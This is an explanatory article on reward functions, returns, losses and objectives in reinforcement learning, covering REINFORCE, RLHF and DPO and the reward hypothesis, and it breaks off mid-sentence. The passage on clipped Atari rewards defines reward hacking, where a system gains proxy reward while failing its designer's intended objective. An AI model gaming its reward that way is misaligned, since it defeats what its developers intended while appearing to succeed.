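# Reward functions and explicit objectives in learning systems

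## What are rewards, returns, losses and objectives?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trying things out and receiving numbers, called rewards, that depend on what happened. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Other learning systems use an explicit objective, a function that assigns a computable or measurable value to each candidate behaviour, model or outcome. Examples include the length of a delivery route and the share of photographs that a classifier mislabels.

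Rewards and objectives both express a purpose in numbers, and people often use the two words interchangeably. The main difference is that a reward scores a single step, while an objective scores a whole behaviour from beginning to end.

### States, actions and policies

A state describes the situation a learner is in, and an action is something the learner can do in that state. A policy, written π, is the rule the learner uses to choose actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Computer scientists usually call the learner an agent and everything outside it the environment.

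A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this is less restrictive than it seems, because one can always expand the state to include the past. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had to do this when they trained a neural network to play seven Atari games, because a single screen image does not show which way a ball is moving. They defined the state as the whole sequence of images and actions so far, but in practice fed the network only the last four frames.

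The reward signal, written r, is the number a learner receives at a given step. The reward function is the rule that produces this number from what happened. It usually has the form R(s, a, s′). A reward of this form is called Markov because it depends only on the latest transition. In the Atari work, the reward function was "the change in the game score", and the reward signal was the size of that change at each step, positive or negative.

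### A robot in a corridor

A corridor has four cells, numbered 0 to 3. A robot starts in cell 0 and can move left or right, but if it moves left in cell 0, it hits the wall and stays there. It receives a reward of 1 for entering cell 3, which ends the episode (one complete run), and 0 for every other move.

The return is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

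The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, the direct route earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. If the robot instead steps right and then back before heading for cell 3, it receives the same reward of 1 on the fifth move rather than the third, and the return drops to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours getting things done early. Murphy also interprets it as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction stops at the next step, so the robot behaves as if each move had a one-in-ten chance of being its last. If γ = 1, every route that reaches cell 3 returns 1, so the detour is as good as the direct route. Only the immediate reward counts at γ = 0, so both moves from cell 0 are worth 0. Murphy works through a similar small grid and leaves the designer to choose both γ and the reward function.

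Policies can involve chance, and so can environments, which is why the standard method compares averages. The expected return of a policy is

J(π) = E[G], the average taken over all the runs that π can produce.

A robot that always moves right has an expected return of J(π) = 0.81. One that moves right nine times in ten and left otherwise has an expected return of about 0.77, because it sometimes takes a longer route. A robot that always moves left scores 0. Ranking policies from worse to better by expected return gives a policy ordering, and standard reinforcement learning searches for a policy at the top of it.

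A value function gives the expected return from a given state under a given policy, V(s) = E[G from s]. For the robot that always moves right, cell 2 has value 1, cell 1 has value 0.9 and cell 0 has value 0.81. Each value equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next cell, which is called the Bellman equation. Values can show which move is better when the immediate rewards are equal. In cell 1 both moves give a reward of 0, but moving right leads to a cell with value 1 and moving left leads to a cell with value 0.81. After one more discount, the right move is worth 0.9 and the left move about 0.73.

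### What corresponds to an objective function

It is tempting to pair the reward function of reinforcement learning with the objective function of ordinary optimisation, since a person writes down each of them and a computer then maximises something. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, matches the vocabulary of several fields differently:

| Field | Term for the score of a whole behaviour | Term for the score of one step |
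|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | return | reward |
| Motion planning | cost, with the sign reversed | cost, with the sign reversed |
| Control theory | cost, with the sign reversed | cost, with the sign reversed |
| Evolutionary algorithms | fitness | none |
| Utility theory | utility | none |
| Optimisation | objective function | none |

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of an objective function is the return or, as Knox notes, more precisely the expected return. Reward has no counterpart in optimisation, because a plain optimisation problem has no steps to score.

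Mixing up the two levels leads to design mistakes. Knox considers a grid in which an agent should reach a goal as fast as possible, with no discounting. One candidate reward function gives 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. Each reward looks sensible on its own, but in the corridor the direct route would return 3 and the route with two wasted moves would return 4, because the robot is rewarded twice for covering the same ground. A robot that paced back and forth for ever would get a still higher return. Knox's sound alternative gives −1 for every move until the goal, so the direct route returns −3 and the detour −5, and the expected return is the negative of the mean time to the goal.

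The sign of a single reward also doesn't mean much. Adding 2 to each of those negative rewards changes the totals from −3 and −5 to 3 and 5, which puts the slower route ahead. Knox notes that adding a constant is harmless only where all possible runs from a given state have the same length. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policies are best.

Reward and return are the same number when an episode lasts a single step. This is true for a system that picks an advertisement and receives 1 for a click. It is also true for a language model that produces one answer to a mathematics problem and receives 1 or 0 from a verifier (a program or model that checks the answer), provided the designer treats the whole answer as one action. Calling "the reward" the objective is often harmless in such cases, but it becomes misleading when the task has many steps.

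### Losses and utilities

A loss is a number, typically a measure of error, that a learning algorithm is designed to minimise. If a model predicts 0.5 and the right answer is 0.7, the squared-error loss is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. Reversing the sign of any objective to be maximised turns it into a loss, so maximising J(π) is the same problem as minimising −J(π).

Reinforcement learning systems, however, often contain a loss that is something other than −J(π). The network of Mnih and colleagues estimated a quantity Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible from then on. Training reduced the squared gap between this estimate and a target:

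loss = (y − Q(s, a))², where y = r + γ × (the highest Q in the next state).

Suppose the corridor robot estimates the value of moving right in cell 1 as 0.5 and the value of its best move in cell 2 as 0.8. The reward is 0, so the target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the loss is about 0.05. The target comes from the network's own estimates, so it shifts as the network learns. In supervised learning, where a model trains on examples with known answers, the targets stay fixed.

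A small loss of this kind does not guarantee good behaviour. If a robot has never reached cell 3 and estimates every move at 0, its rewards and targets so far are all 0, so its loss on everything it has experienced is exactly zero. If it keeps pacing between cells 0 and 1, its return is also zero.

A utility function U, a concept from decision theory, represents preferences over outcomes or whole histories as numbers, and the expected value of those numbers determines how gambles rank. A gamble that gives history h with probability p(h) has expected utility Σ p(h)U(h). Murphy describes searching for a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards as an instance of maximising expected utility, with the return as U.

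Ranking outcomes correctly is not enough when the objective is expected return. Knox gives the example of a car for which a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. Any passenger would rank the outcomes in this order. But a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. These numbers are therefore wrong for someone who would rather stay at home than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

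### Learning from scores and learning from answers

Rewards also differ from the feedback that most machine learning uses. They are evaluative, meaning that they rate what the learner did, whereas instructive feedback gives the right action. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) classifies the ways people teach machines by this distinction. Its examples of evaluative feedback include a number between −1 and 1, "Correct" or "Wrong", and a preference between two demonstrated runs. Instructive feedback, which the survey also calls corrective, implies that the action was wrong and adds what the learner should have done.

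A photograph's label gives the correct answer whatever the classifier guessed, but a reward gives information only about the action taken. The Atari games that Mnih and colleagues used offered between 4 and 18 possible actions, and a poor reward for one of 18 does not show whether any of the other 17 would have been better. A learner that works from rewards therefore has to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best. The researchers made their network act entirely at random at first, and lowered the share of random actions to one in ten over the first million frames.

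The reward in the corridor is a poor teacher even by evaluative standards, since a left move and a right move in cell 1 both earn 0. Mnih and colleagues described the rewards that such algorithms must learn from as "frequently sparse, noisy and delayed". These are three separate troubles:

- A reward is sparse when it is zero for almost all states and actions. A robot in a corridor of a thousand cells, with one paying cell at the far end, has a very sparse reward.
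- A reward is noisy when the same transition earns different numbers on different occasions. If a faulty sensor misses one arrival in ten, entering cell 3 pays 1 on most runs and 0 on the rest, with a mean of 0.9.
- A reward is delayed when it arrives well after the actions that earned it. In the Atari games the gap could run to thousands of steps.

Sparse and delayed rewards need not occur together. A slot machine pays out rarely but immediately, so its reward is sparse without being delayed. Experimenters can also delay rewards deliberately. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) altered tennis, Breakout and Pac-Man so that the learner received no reward until the game ended, when it received the final score all at once. According to the paper, this left the optimisation problem unchanged but made the task harder for the algorithms. This suggests that what a reward specifies is different from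 what a learner can get out of it.

### Four meanings of "the objective"

When someone mentions the objective of a learning system, they may have any of four things in mind. The Atari work had all four.

The intended objective is what the designer wants the system to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, Mnih and colleagues wanted a single design that could learn to play as many of the Atari games as possible.

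Another is the reward function that the designer writes. Theirs was initially the change in score, but the scale of scores varies greatly from game to game, so during training they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. The training signal was then a proxy reward, which stands in for the intended objective. They acknowledged the drawback that the network could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. Suppose a game offers either two targets worth 10 points each or one target worth 200. Ignoring discounting, hitting the two targets earns more proxy reward (2 against 1), even though hitting the single target adds more to the score (200 against 20). This kind of mismatch makes reward hacking possible, in which a system gains proxy reward in a way that fails the intended objective.

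People also use the word for the quantity that the algorithm optimises. Here that was the expected discounted return of the clipped rewards, which the algorithm optimised indirectly by reducing a squared error. In the final tests, the researchers measured play on the unmodified games rather than any of these quantities.

Lastly, "the objective" can mean whatever the trained system itself pursues, if it pursues anything. Training produces a network that maps screens to actions, and that network can keep playing after the rewards stop. The definition of return doesn't determine what the network is aiming at. Suppose two robots have trained in the corridor, and one has learned "move right" while the other has learned "find the rewarded cell". Both take the direct route and get a return of 0.81. We could tell them apart only by putting them in a different corridor, with the rewarded cell to the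 left of the start.

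## Is learning from reward a special case of optimising an objective, or the reverse?

Formally, learning from reward and optimising an objective are each a special case of the other. Expected return assigns a number to every policy, so a learner that maximises it is optimising an explicit objective. Conversely, any score for a finished candidate can serve as the reward in a single-step task. Translating between the two doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can change how much a learner finds out from each attempt, and this accounts for most of the practical difference.

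### Expected return as a function of the policy

A policy usually has parameters θ, adjustable numbers such as the weights of a neural network. Changing θ changes the probabilities of actions, and so the expected return, J(θ). Suppose the corridor robot has one parameter, the probability p of moving right in any cell. Someone who knows the layout can calculate J for any p (at p = 0.5 it is about 0.43) and see that it is highest at p = 1. Finding the best p is then ordinary optimisation in one variable.

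The robot doesn't know the layout, so it has to estimate from experience which way to change θ. It needs the gradient ∇J, the rate at which J changes as each parameter changes. REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, estimates the gradient from the learner's own runs.

The derivation is easiest for a task with one step. Expected return is the reward of each action weighted by its probability:

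J(θ) = Σ π(a) R(a)

The rewards do not depend on θ, so only the probabilities change:

∇J = Σ ∇π(a) R(a)

This sum covers every action, including those the learner has not tried. The chain rule for logarithms gives ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), and substituting this turns the sum into an average over the actions that the policy actually takes:

∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a) = E[R(a) ∇log π(a)]

The term ∇log π(a), called the score function, gives the direction to move θ to make action a more likely. The learner can compute it because it has access to its own policy. REINFORCE takes an action, multiplies the score function by the reward, and moves θ a small step in the direction of the product.

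For a longer task, the probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The transition terms do not contain θ, so they vanish when we differentiate, leaving

∇J = E[G × Σ ∇log π(a | s)], with the inner sum over all the steps of the run.

A learner can therefore increase J without knowing how its environment works or having a formula for the reward. G could even be a single score that someone gives the whole run at the end.

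Suppose button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives 0. The probability of pressing A is π(A) = σ(θ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. At θ = 0, each button has probability 0.5. The expected reward J equals π(A), and its gradient is π(A) × (1 − π(A)) = 0.25. The score function is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so a press of A gives a gradient estimate of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and a press of B gives 0 × (−0.5) = 0. Since the two presses are equally likely, the estimates average to the true gradient of 0.25.

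The estimates can vary much more than this. If both rewards increase by 10, the samples become 5.5 and −5. They still average 0.25, but the learner needs many more presses to estimate that average accurately. Subtracting 0.5 from the original rewards removes the variation, because both samples then equal 0.25. This is why practitioners often subtract an estimate of the average reward, called a baseline.

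*Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) distinguishes this optimisation view of reinforcement learning from a dynamic programming view, which covers methods that learn Q-values, such as the Atari player of Mnih and colleagues. The paper describes expected reward as a non-differentiable objective, which is slightly imprecise, since J had a gradient in the example. The difficulty is that the reward can't be differentiated with respect to the sampled action, because a button press can't be moved slightly from B towards A.

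### Labels as rewards

Conversely, any explicit objective F that scores candidates can be turned into a reward-learning problem. Choosing a candidate y is the single action, and its reward is F(y). If the learner chooses y with probability π(y), its expected return is Σ π(y)F(y), which is highest when all the probability is on the best candidates. For example, a learner looking for a short delivery route can be given a reward of minus the length of each route it proposes.

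Supervised learning can also be framed as learning from reward. The photograph is the state, the guess is the action, the reward is minus the loss, and the episode ends after one guess. Expected return is then minus the expected loss, so the two objectives rank classifiers identically. In their 2004 book chapter *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich note that this conversion is always possible but doubt that anyone would want it, because the reward problem is harder.

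Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal and starts with a probability of 0.1 for each. In ordinary training, it receives the correct label, such as "otter". With reward, it draws one guess from its probabilities and receives only a 1 if the guess is right or a 0 if it is wrong. The label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of information, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. The reward for a first guess carries about 0.47 bits on average.

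Labels and rewards produce different updates. Such a classifier typically computes one number per class and converts the ten numbers into probabilities. A label produces an update of +0.9 to the number for "otter" and −0.1 to each of the others. With rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE makes the same update when the guess happens to be "otter", which is one time in ten, and otherwise makes none. The average update to the number for "otter" is therefore only +0.09. In general, the gradient of expected reward equals the supervised gradient multiplied by the current probability of the right answer. A classifier that gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand would learn from only one guess in a thousand. A baseline would let it learn something from wrong guesses too, but a wrong guess still rules out only one class of ten.

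When the guess is right, the reward update is the same as a supervised update that uses the learner's own guess as the label. In this sense, reinforcement learning is supervised learning on the learner's successful guesses, a description close to the title of Eysenbach and colleagues' "Reinforcement Learning is Supervised Learning on Optimized Data".

The reward version also discards the loss for every answer the classifier did not give. With a label and a known loss function, a computer can calculate the loss for all ten answers, which is useful if mistaking an otter for a beaver is less serious than mistaking it for a bus. The reward version discards the derivative as well. In the earlier squared-error example, with a prediction of 0.5 and a right answer of 0.7, the derivative is −0.4, so increasing the prediction will reduce the loss. A reward of −0.04 on its own is equally consistent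 with a right answer of 0.3, so the learner has to try another prediction to find out whether the right answer is higher or lower.

Some writers accept a broad use of the term "reinforcement learning". The essay *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* groups prediction accuracy and game scores together as concrete feedback, and calls learning from any such feedback reinforcement learning. It justifies this by counting forming or updating a representation as an action. The convention is reasonable for discussing any system that trains on a measurable score, but it hides the difference between being told the right answer ("otter") and being told only that an answer was wrong.

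### Why rewards do not simply become labels

Barto and Dietterich consider whether a reward task can be turned into a supervised one and conclude, "In general, there is no way to do this". This doesn't contradict the first half of the argument, because maximising J is always an optimisation problem, whereas supervised learning is narrower, with right answers and a fixed source of examples.

Their illustration is a person walking around with a mobile phone, looking for a good signal. Each reading shows how strong the signal is at the current spot, but not which way to walk. One could define the loss at each spot as the regret, which is the signal strength at the best spot minus the strength at the current one. But the walker cannot measure regret without knowing the best signal available, and once they have found the best spot, they no longer need to measure it.

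Barto and Dietterich attribute this to the kind of search involved. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory recognises the name on sight and can stop. Someone looking for the best spot has to visit worse spots to know that they are worse, because "best" is relative.

One workaround is to collect readings, use supervised learning to fit a model of signal strength, and go where the model predicts the strongest signal. However, accuracy is the wrong target for this model. If three spots have signals of 2, 5 and 9, a model that predicts 0, 1 and 100 has a large error but still leads to the right spot. A model that predicts 2, 5 and 4 is much more accurate overall but leads to the wrong one. Barto and Dietterich suggest requiring the model to rank the examples correctly, but they do not regard the resulting problem as equivalent to supervised learning.

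Tasks with many steps add another difficulty, because the learner's actions determine which situations it meets. Barto and Dietterich consider a program that learns to steer a car by copying an expert driver. The expert stays in the lane, so the training examples contain only positions in the lane. Even if the program steers correctly in 99.99% of those positions, one mistake can put two wheels on the verge, where the program has no examples, and the next may take the car off the road. At ten decisions a second, the first mistake would come after about 17 minutes on average. ALVINN, an early self-steering project, dealt with this by generating artificial examples of a car well out of position.

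A system that learns to drive from reward controls the car itself, so it encounters the edge of the road, and a large negative reward for crashing can teach it to keep away from the edge of its lane. Reward learners can also outperform their teachers. Barto and Dietterich cite the backgammon program TD-Gammon, whose play led human experts to change how they handled certain positions.

They conclude that supervised learning cannot solve such problems "even with a perfect teacher". That seems too strong. A teacher who sat beside the learner and named the right steering at every moment, including on the verge, would provide labels for the situations the learner gets into. The program that copied the expert had good labels, but for the wrong situations. A learner can have only a score to learn from without having to generate its own data, or the reverse.

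### Rewards turned back into a loss

The conversion does succeed in one important case. Developers often fine-tune language models on human preferences, which they collect by having people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model.

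Both methods need an assumption about how choices relate to rewards, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt and r(x, y) is the reward of answer y. Equal rewards give each answer a 0.5 probability of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a probability of 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives it 0.88. These probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. Training the reward model means minimising an ordinary classification loss, −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), over the collected pairs, where y_w is the answer the person chose and y_l is the one they rejected.

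The second stage of RLHF usually maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, normally the language model before this stage. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π, which grows as the new policy moves away from the old one. The number β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the model close to answers that the reward model can judge accurately, and preserves some variety in its output.

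This objective has an exact solution. Dividing by β and collecting the logarithms, Rafailov and colleagues rewrite the problem as minimising

E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to 1. Let Z(x) be their sum over all answers, and define

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

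Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and β = 1. Then π\* gives the better answer a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.73. Its value under the penalised objective is 0.62, compared with 0.5 for the reference policy and 0.31 for always giving the better answer. With β = 0.1, the penalty is so weak that π\* gives the better answer a probability above 0.9999.

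Next, Rafailov and colleagues solve the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is hopelessly expensive to compute for a language model. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Putting the policy under training in place of π\* gives the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

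loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))

Training reduces this loss on a fixed list of pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling of new answers. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that the reference policy in the loss still brings in the KL penalty implicitly.

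In the two-answer example, suppose people choose the better answer 73% of the time. RLHF would first fit a reward difference of 1, then train a policy that gives that answer with probability 0.73. With β = 1, DPO trains the policy to the same probability without fitting a separate reward model first.

This trick only works with the penalty. Without it, rewards of 1 and 0 would have the same best policy as rewards of 100 and 0, which is always to give the first answer, so nobody could recover the reward from the policy. With the penalty, each policy that gives every answer some probability corresponds to one reward function, apart from a constant for each prompt. It also helps that people have already compared the answers, because the phone user had to walk around to get this kind of relative judgement.

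Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with RLHF using PPO, a popular algorithm derived from REINFORCE that limits how much each update can change the policy. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. For a while, the reward model seemed unnecessary.

### Why the detour through a reward can still help

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) cite several comparisons in which methods that train a reward model and sample new answers from the language model beat purely offline methods such as DPO. They found this odd because a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the data it was trained on, and sampling from a language model doesn't produce new human judgements.

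They also proved that the two routes can produce the same policy. A policy gives each answer a log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time). If the available reward models are exactly these log-probability functions, then the best-fitting reward model is the log-probability function of the best-fitting policy. Maximising that reward plus entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability, returns the same policy. A similar theorem shows that RLHF matches DPO when training uses a reference policy. Both proofs assume perfect optimisation, and the second also assumes that the available policies include the ideal solutions.

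To find out what goes differently in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. Offline DPO used the human preference pairs directly. For online DPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, drew 25 summaries per post from the current model, and used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair. The loss function and training settings were the same throughout. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the percentage of test posts on which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one:

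| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With 600 test posts, the sampling error on each figure is about two points, so online DPO's advantage of roughly six points over one pass of offline DPO is probably real. Its size is less certain, because in the first version of the paper Swamy and colleagues reported a gap of 10 to 12 points, roughly constant across different amounts of preference data. Online DPO is also a rather mild form of reinforcement learning here, since the researchers sampled once from the starting model rather than continuously. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of training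 on freshly sampled, reward-labelled pairs, and provides little evidence about REINFORCE or PPO.

The researchers then tested several explanations for the gap. Better control of the distance from the reference policy could not account for all of it, because both methods used the same regulariser. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1 to 56.6, which suggests that extra samples do little to make optimisation easier when they add no information. The researchers also replaced the human pairs with a narrow set, generated by the supervised model and labelled by GPT-4o, to test whether the gap arose because reward models make better use of varied data. Online training still raised the offline model's win rate from 56.8 to 65.2.

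Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained on the same pairs, and were better at picking out good summaries from a batch. That might explain the gap, but it leaves open why two networks with the same starting point and data should differ.

Swamy and colleagues propose that checking a solution is often simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, a reward model needs to learn only that a good path reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model will be more accurate than a policy trained on the same data. Reinforcement learning then finds the optimal policy for that reward, so the procedure only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search all policies.

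This also explains how the equivalence theorem can be true and yet unhelpful. Finding the best policy for a reward takes a hard reinforcement learning computation, while getting Q-values from a policy takes little more than a logarithm. DPO fits a quantity that behaves like a Q-function, even though it looks like a reward in the formula. A Q-function already includes the consequences of later choices and is about as hard to learn as the policy itself.

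The idea can be tested, because it implies that online training's advantage should vanish when checking a summary is as hard as producing one. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, which leave hardly any later choices to plan for. Online training raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's words match a human-written reference that the model cannot see. A good checker would need the information in the references, which would also be enough to write the summaries. Online training changed the ROUGE-L score from 0.354 to 0.352.

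These are good tests, and the two-word result is hard to attribute to the switch to GPT-4o labels, since the narrow dataset also used GPT-4o labels and still showed a large gain. Still, the evidence comes from one summarisation task and fairly small models. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals. They expect a wider gap on tasks that need longer planning, but did not test this.

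Summarisation is also an unusual setting for reinforcement learning, because writing another summary reveals nothing new about what people prefer. The steering program, by contrast, learns about the verge by driving onto it, and a language model that submits a mathematics answer to a verifier receives a verdict that wasn't in the training data (leaving aside verifiers that make mistakes). So learning from reward and optimising an objective are each formally a special case of the other, but this doesn't show how hard a problem will be to learn. That depends much more on what information the learner gets after each attempt, and on whether its actions determine the data it sees next.

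## When can a goal be written as a reward function?

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose "can be well thought of as maximization of the expected value" of a sum of rewards. If he is right, a designer can specify any goal for a learning system with a reward function alone.

The hypothesis is hard to check because "goals" and "well thought of" could mean several things. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) made it precise and proved that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the preferences behind the goal satisfy five conditions. Four of these are standard in decision theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences change when something else happens first. Ordinary tasks can fail the fifth condition, though a designer can often fix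 this by including more of the past in the state.

### Three ways to express a goal

A designer who wants a reward function to express a goal might want it to make one particular policy optimal, rank a set of acceptable policies above all others, or reproduce a full ordering of policies.

A simple Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if the policy is stationary (it depends only on the current state) and deterministic (it always takes the same action in a given state). *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows this in an appendix, using a reward of 0 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) does the same with +1 and −1.

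However, the designer has to know the right action in every state before writing such a reward, which leaves the learner little to work out. The reward may also rank policies other than the best one badly. Suppose the corridor robot receives 0 for each move right and −1 for each move left, with γ = 0.9. A robot that bumps into the left wall six times and then walks straight to cell 3 has a return of −4.69. A robot that walks to cell 2 and then paces between cells 1 and 2 forever has a return of −4.26. The robot that never arrives therefore scores higher than the one that does, even though always moving right still scores highest.

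Skalse and Abate prefer to treat a task as a full ordering of policies because training in a complex environment, such as a robotics problem, rarely finds the best policy. The reward therefore also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

Specifying a set of policies with a reward function is harder than specifying a single policy. Skalse and Abate prove that a set can be exactly the optimal policies for some Markov reward only if it consists of all policies that choose from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. This is because all optimal policies share the same Q-values. If two optimal policies take different actions in a state, both actions are equally good there, so any mixture of the two policies is also optimal.

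A Markov reward cannot express the instruction "always go in the same direction", because if always going north and always going east are both optimal, then so is going north in some places and east in others. It also cannot make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

### Turning any utility into a reward

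In a single-step task, the value of an objective can serve directly as the reward. A similar conversion works for tasks with many steps. Start with a utility function u that gives a number to every history h, meaning everything that has happened so far, and write h·t for the same history after one more transition t. Then let each step's reward be the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

If h₀ is the empty history and hₙ is the history after n steps, the rewards add up to

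[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ) − u(h₀)

In this telescoping sum, every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the empty history has utility 0, the undiscounted return equals the utility of the whole run, so maximising expected return is the same as maximising expected utility.

Suppose the corridor robot should touch the left wall before going to cell 3. A run has utility 0.2 once the robot has touched the wall, 1 if it then reaches cell 3, and 0 otherwise. If the robot moves left, right, right, right, its rewards are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.8, which add up to 1. If it goes straight to cell 3, its rewards are all 0.

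The final move from cell 2 to cell 3 is the same transition in both runs, but it earns 0.8 in one and 0 in the other. The reward depends on the earlier history, so it is not Markov. Computing it here only requires remembering whether the robot touched the wall, but Bowling and colleagues point out that, in general, computing such a reward requires a complete memory of the run. With two actions there are over a million possible action sequences of length 20, and each might need its own number. A Markov reward for the corridor needs only six numbers, one for each move from cells 0, 1 and 2.

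The essay *Utility versus Reward function* proves that rewards and utilities are equivalent in this sense when the agent knows how many steps it will take. When a run can last forever, the essay defines each reward as the change in expected utility, assuming that the agent follows a fixed reference policy from then on. This can go wrong if the reference policy is badly chosen. Suppose an agent chooses A or B at every step, and its utility is 1 if it never chooses B and 0 if it ever does. If the reference policy is to always choose B, the expected utility is 0 after any finite history, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to choose A. A different reward function would work for this goal. Without discounting, a reward of −1 for the first B and 0 for everything else would rank the policies correctly.

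### When the reward can forget the past

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories when chance is involved. These preferences do not depend on the environment, which only determines which histories can occur. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the gamble it produces is always at least as good as the other's.

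In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when preferences between gambles fit a utility function. Their theorem uses four axioms, which Bowling and colleagues illustrate with food:

- Completeness: given any two options, you prefer one of them or are indifferent.
- Transitivity: if you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, you prefer an apple to chocolate.
- Independence: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
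- Continuity: if you rank a banana between an apple and chocolate, then some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function ranks every gamble by its expected utility. To find the utilities, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assign 1 to the best option and 0 to the worst, then look for the gamble between those two that is exactly as good as each remaining option. For example, if an apple is the best option, chocolate is the worst, and a banana is as good as a 60% chance of an apple and a 40% chance of chocolate, the banana's utility is 0.6. Choosing different numbers for the best and worst options would rescale the utilities but leave the preferences unchanged.

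These axioms guarantee a reward through the change-in-utility construction, but it might depend on the whole history. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. The idea is that putting the same transition t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, which depends only on t. In terms of utilities,

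u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where A and B are histories or gambles over them. An axiom about preferences can't assume that utilities already exist, so Bowling and colleagues rearrange the equation into a comparison of two gambles:

- t then A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B straight away
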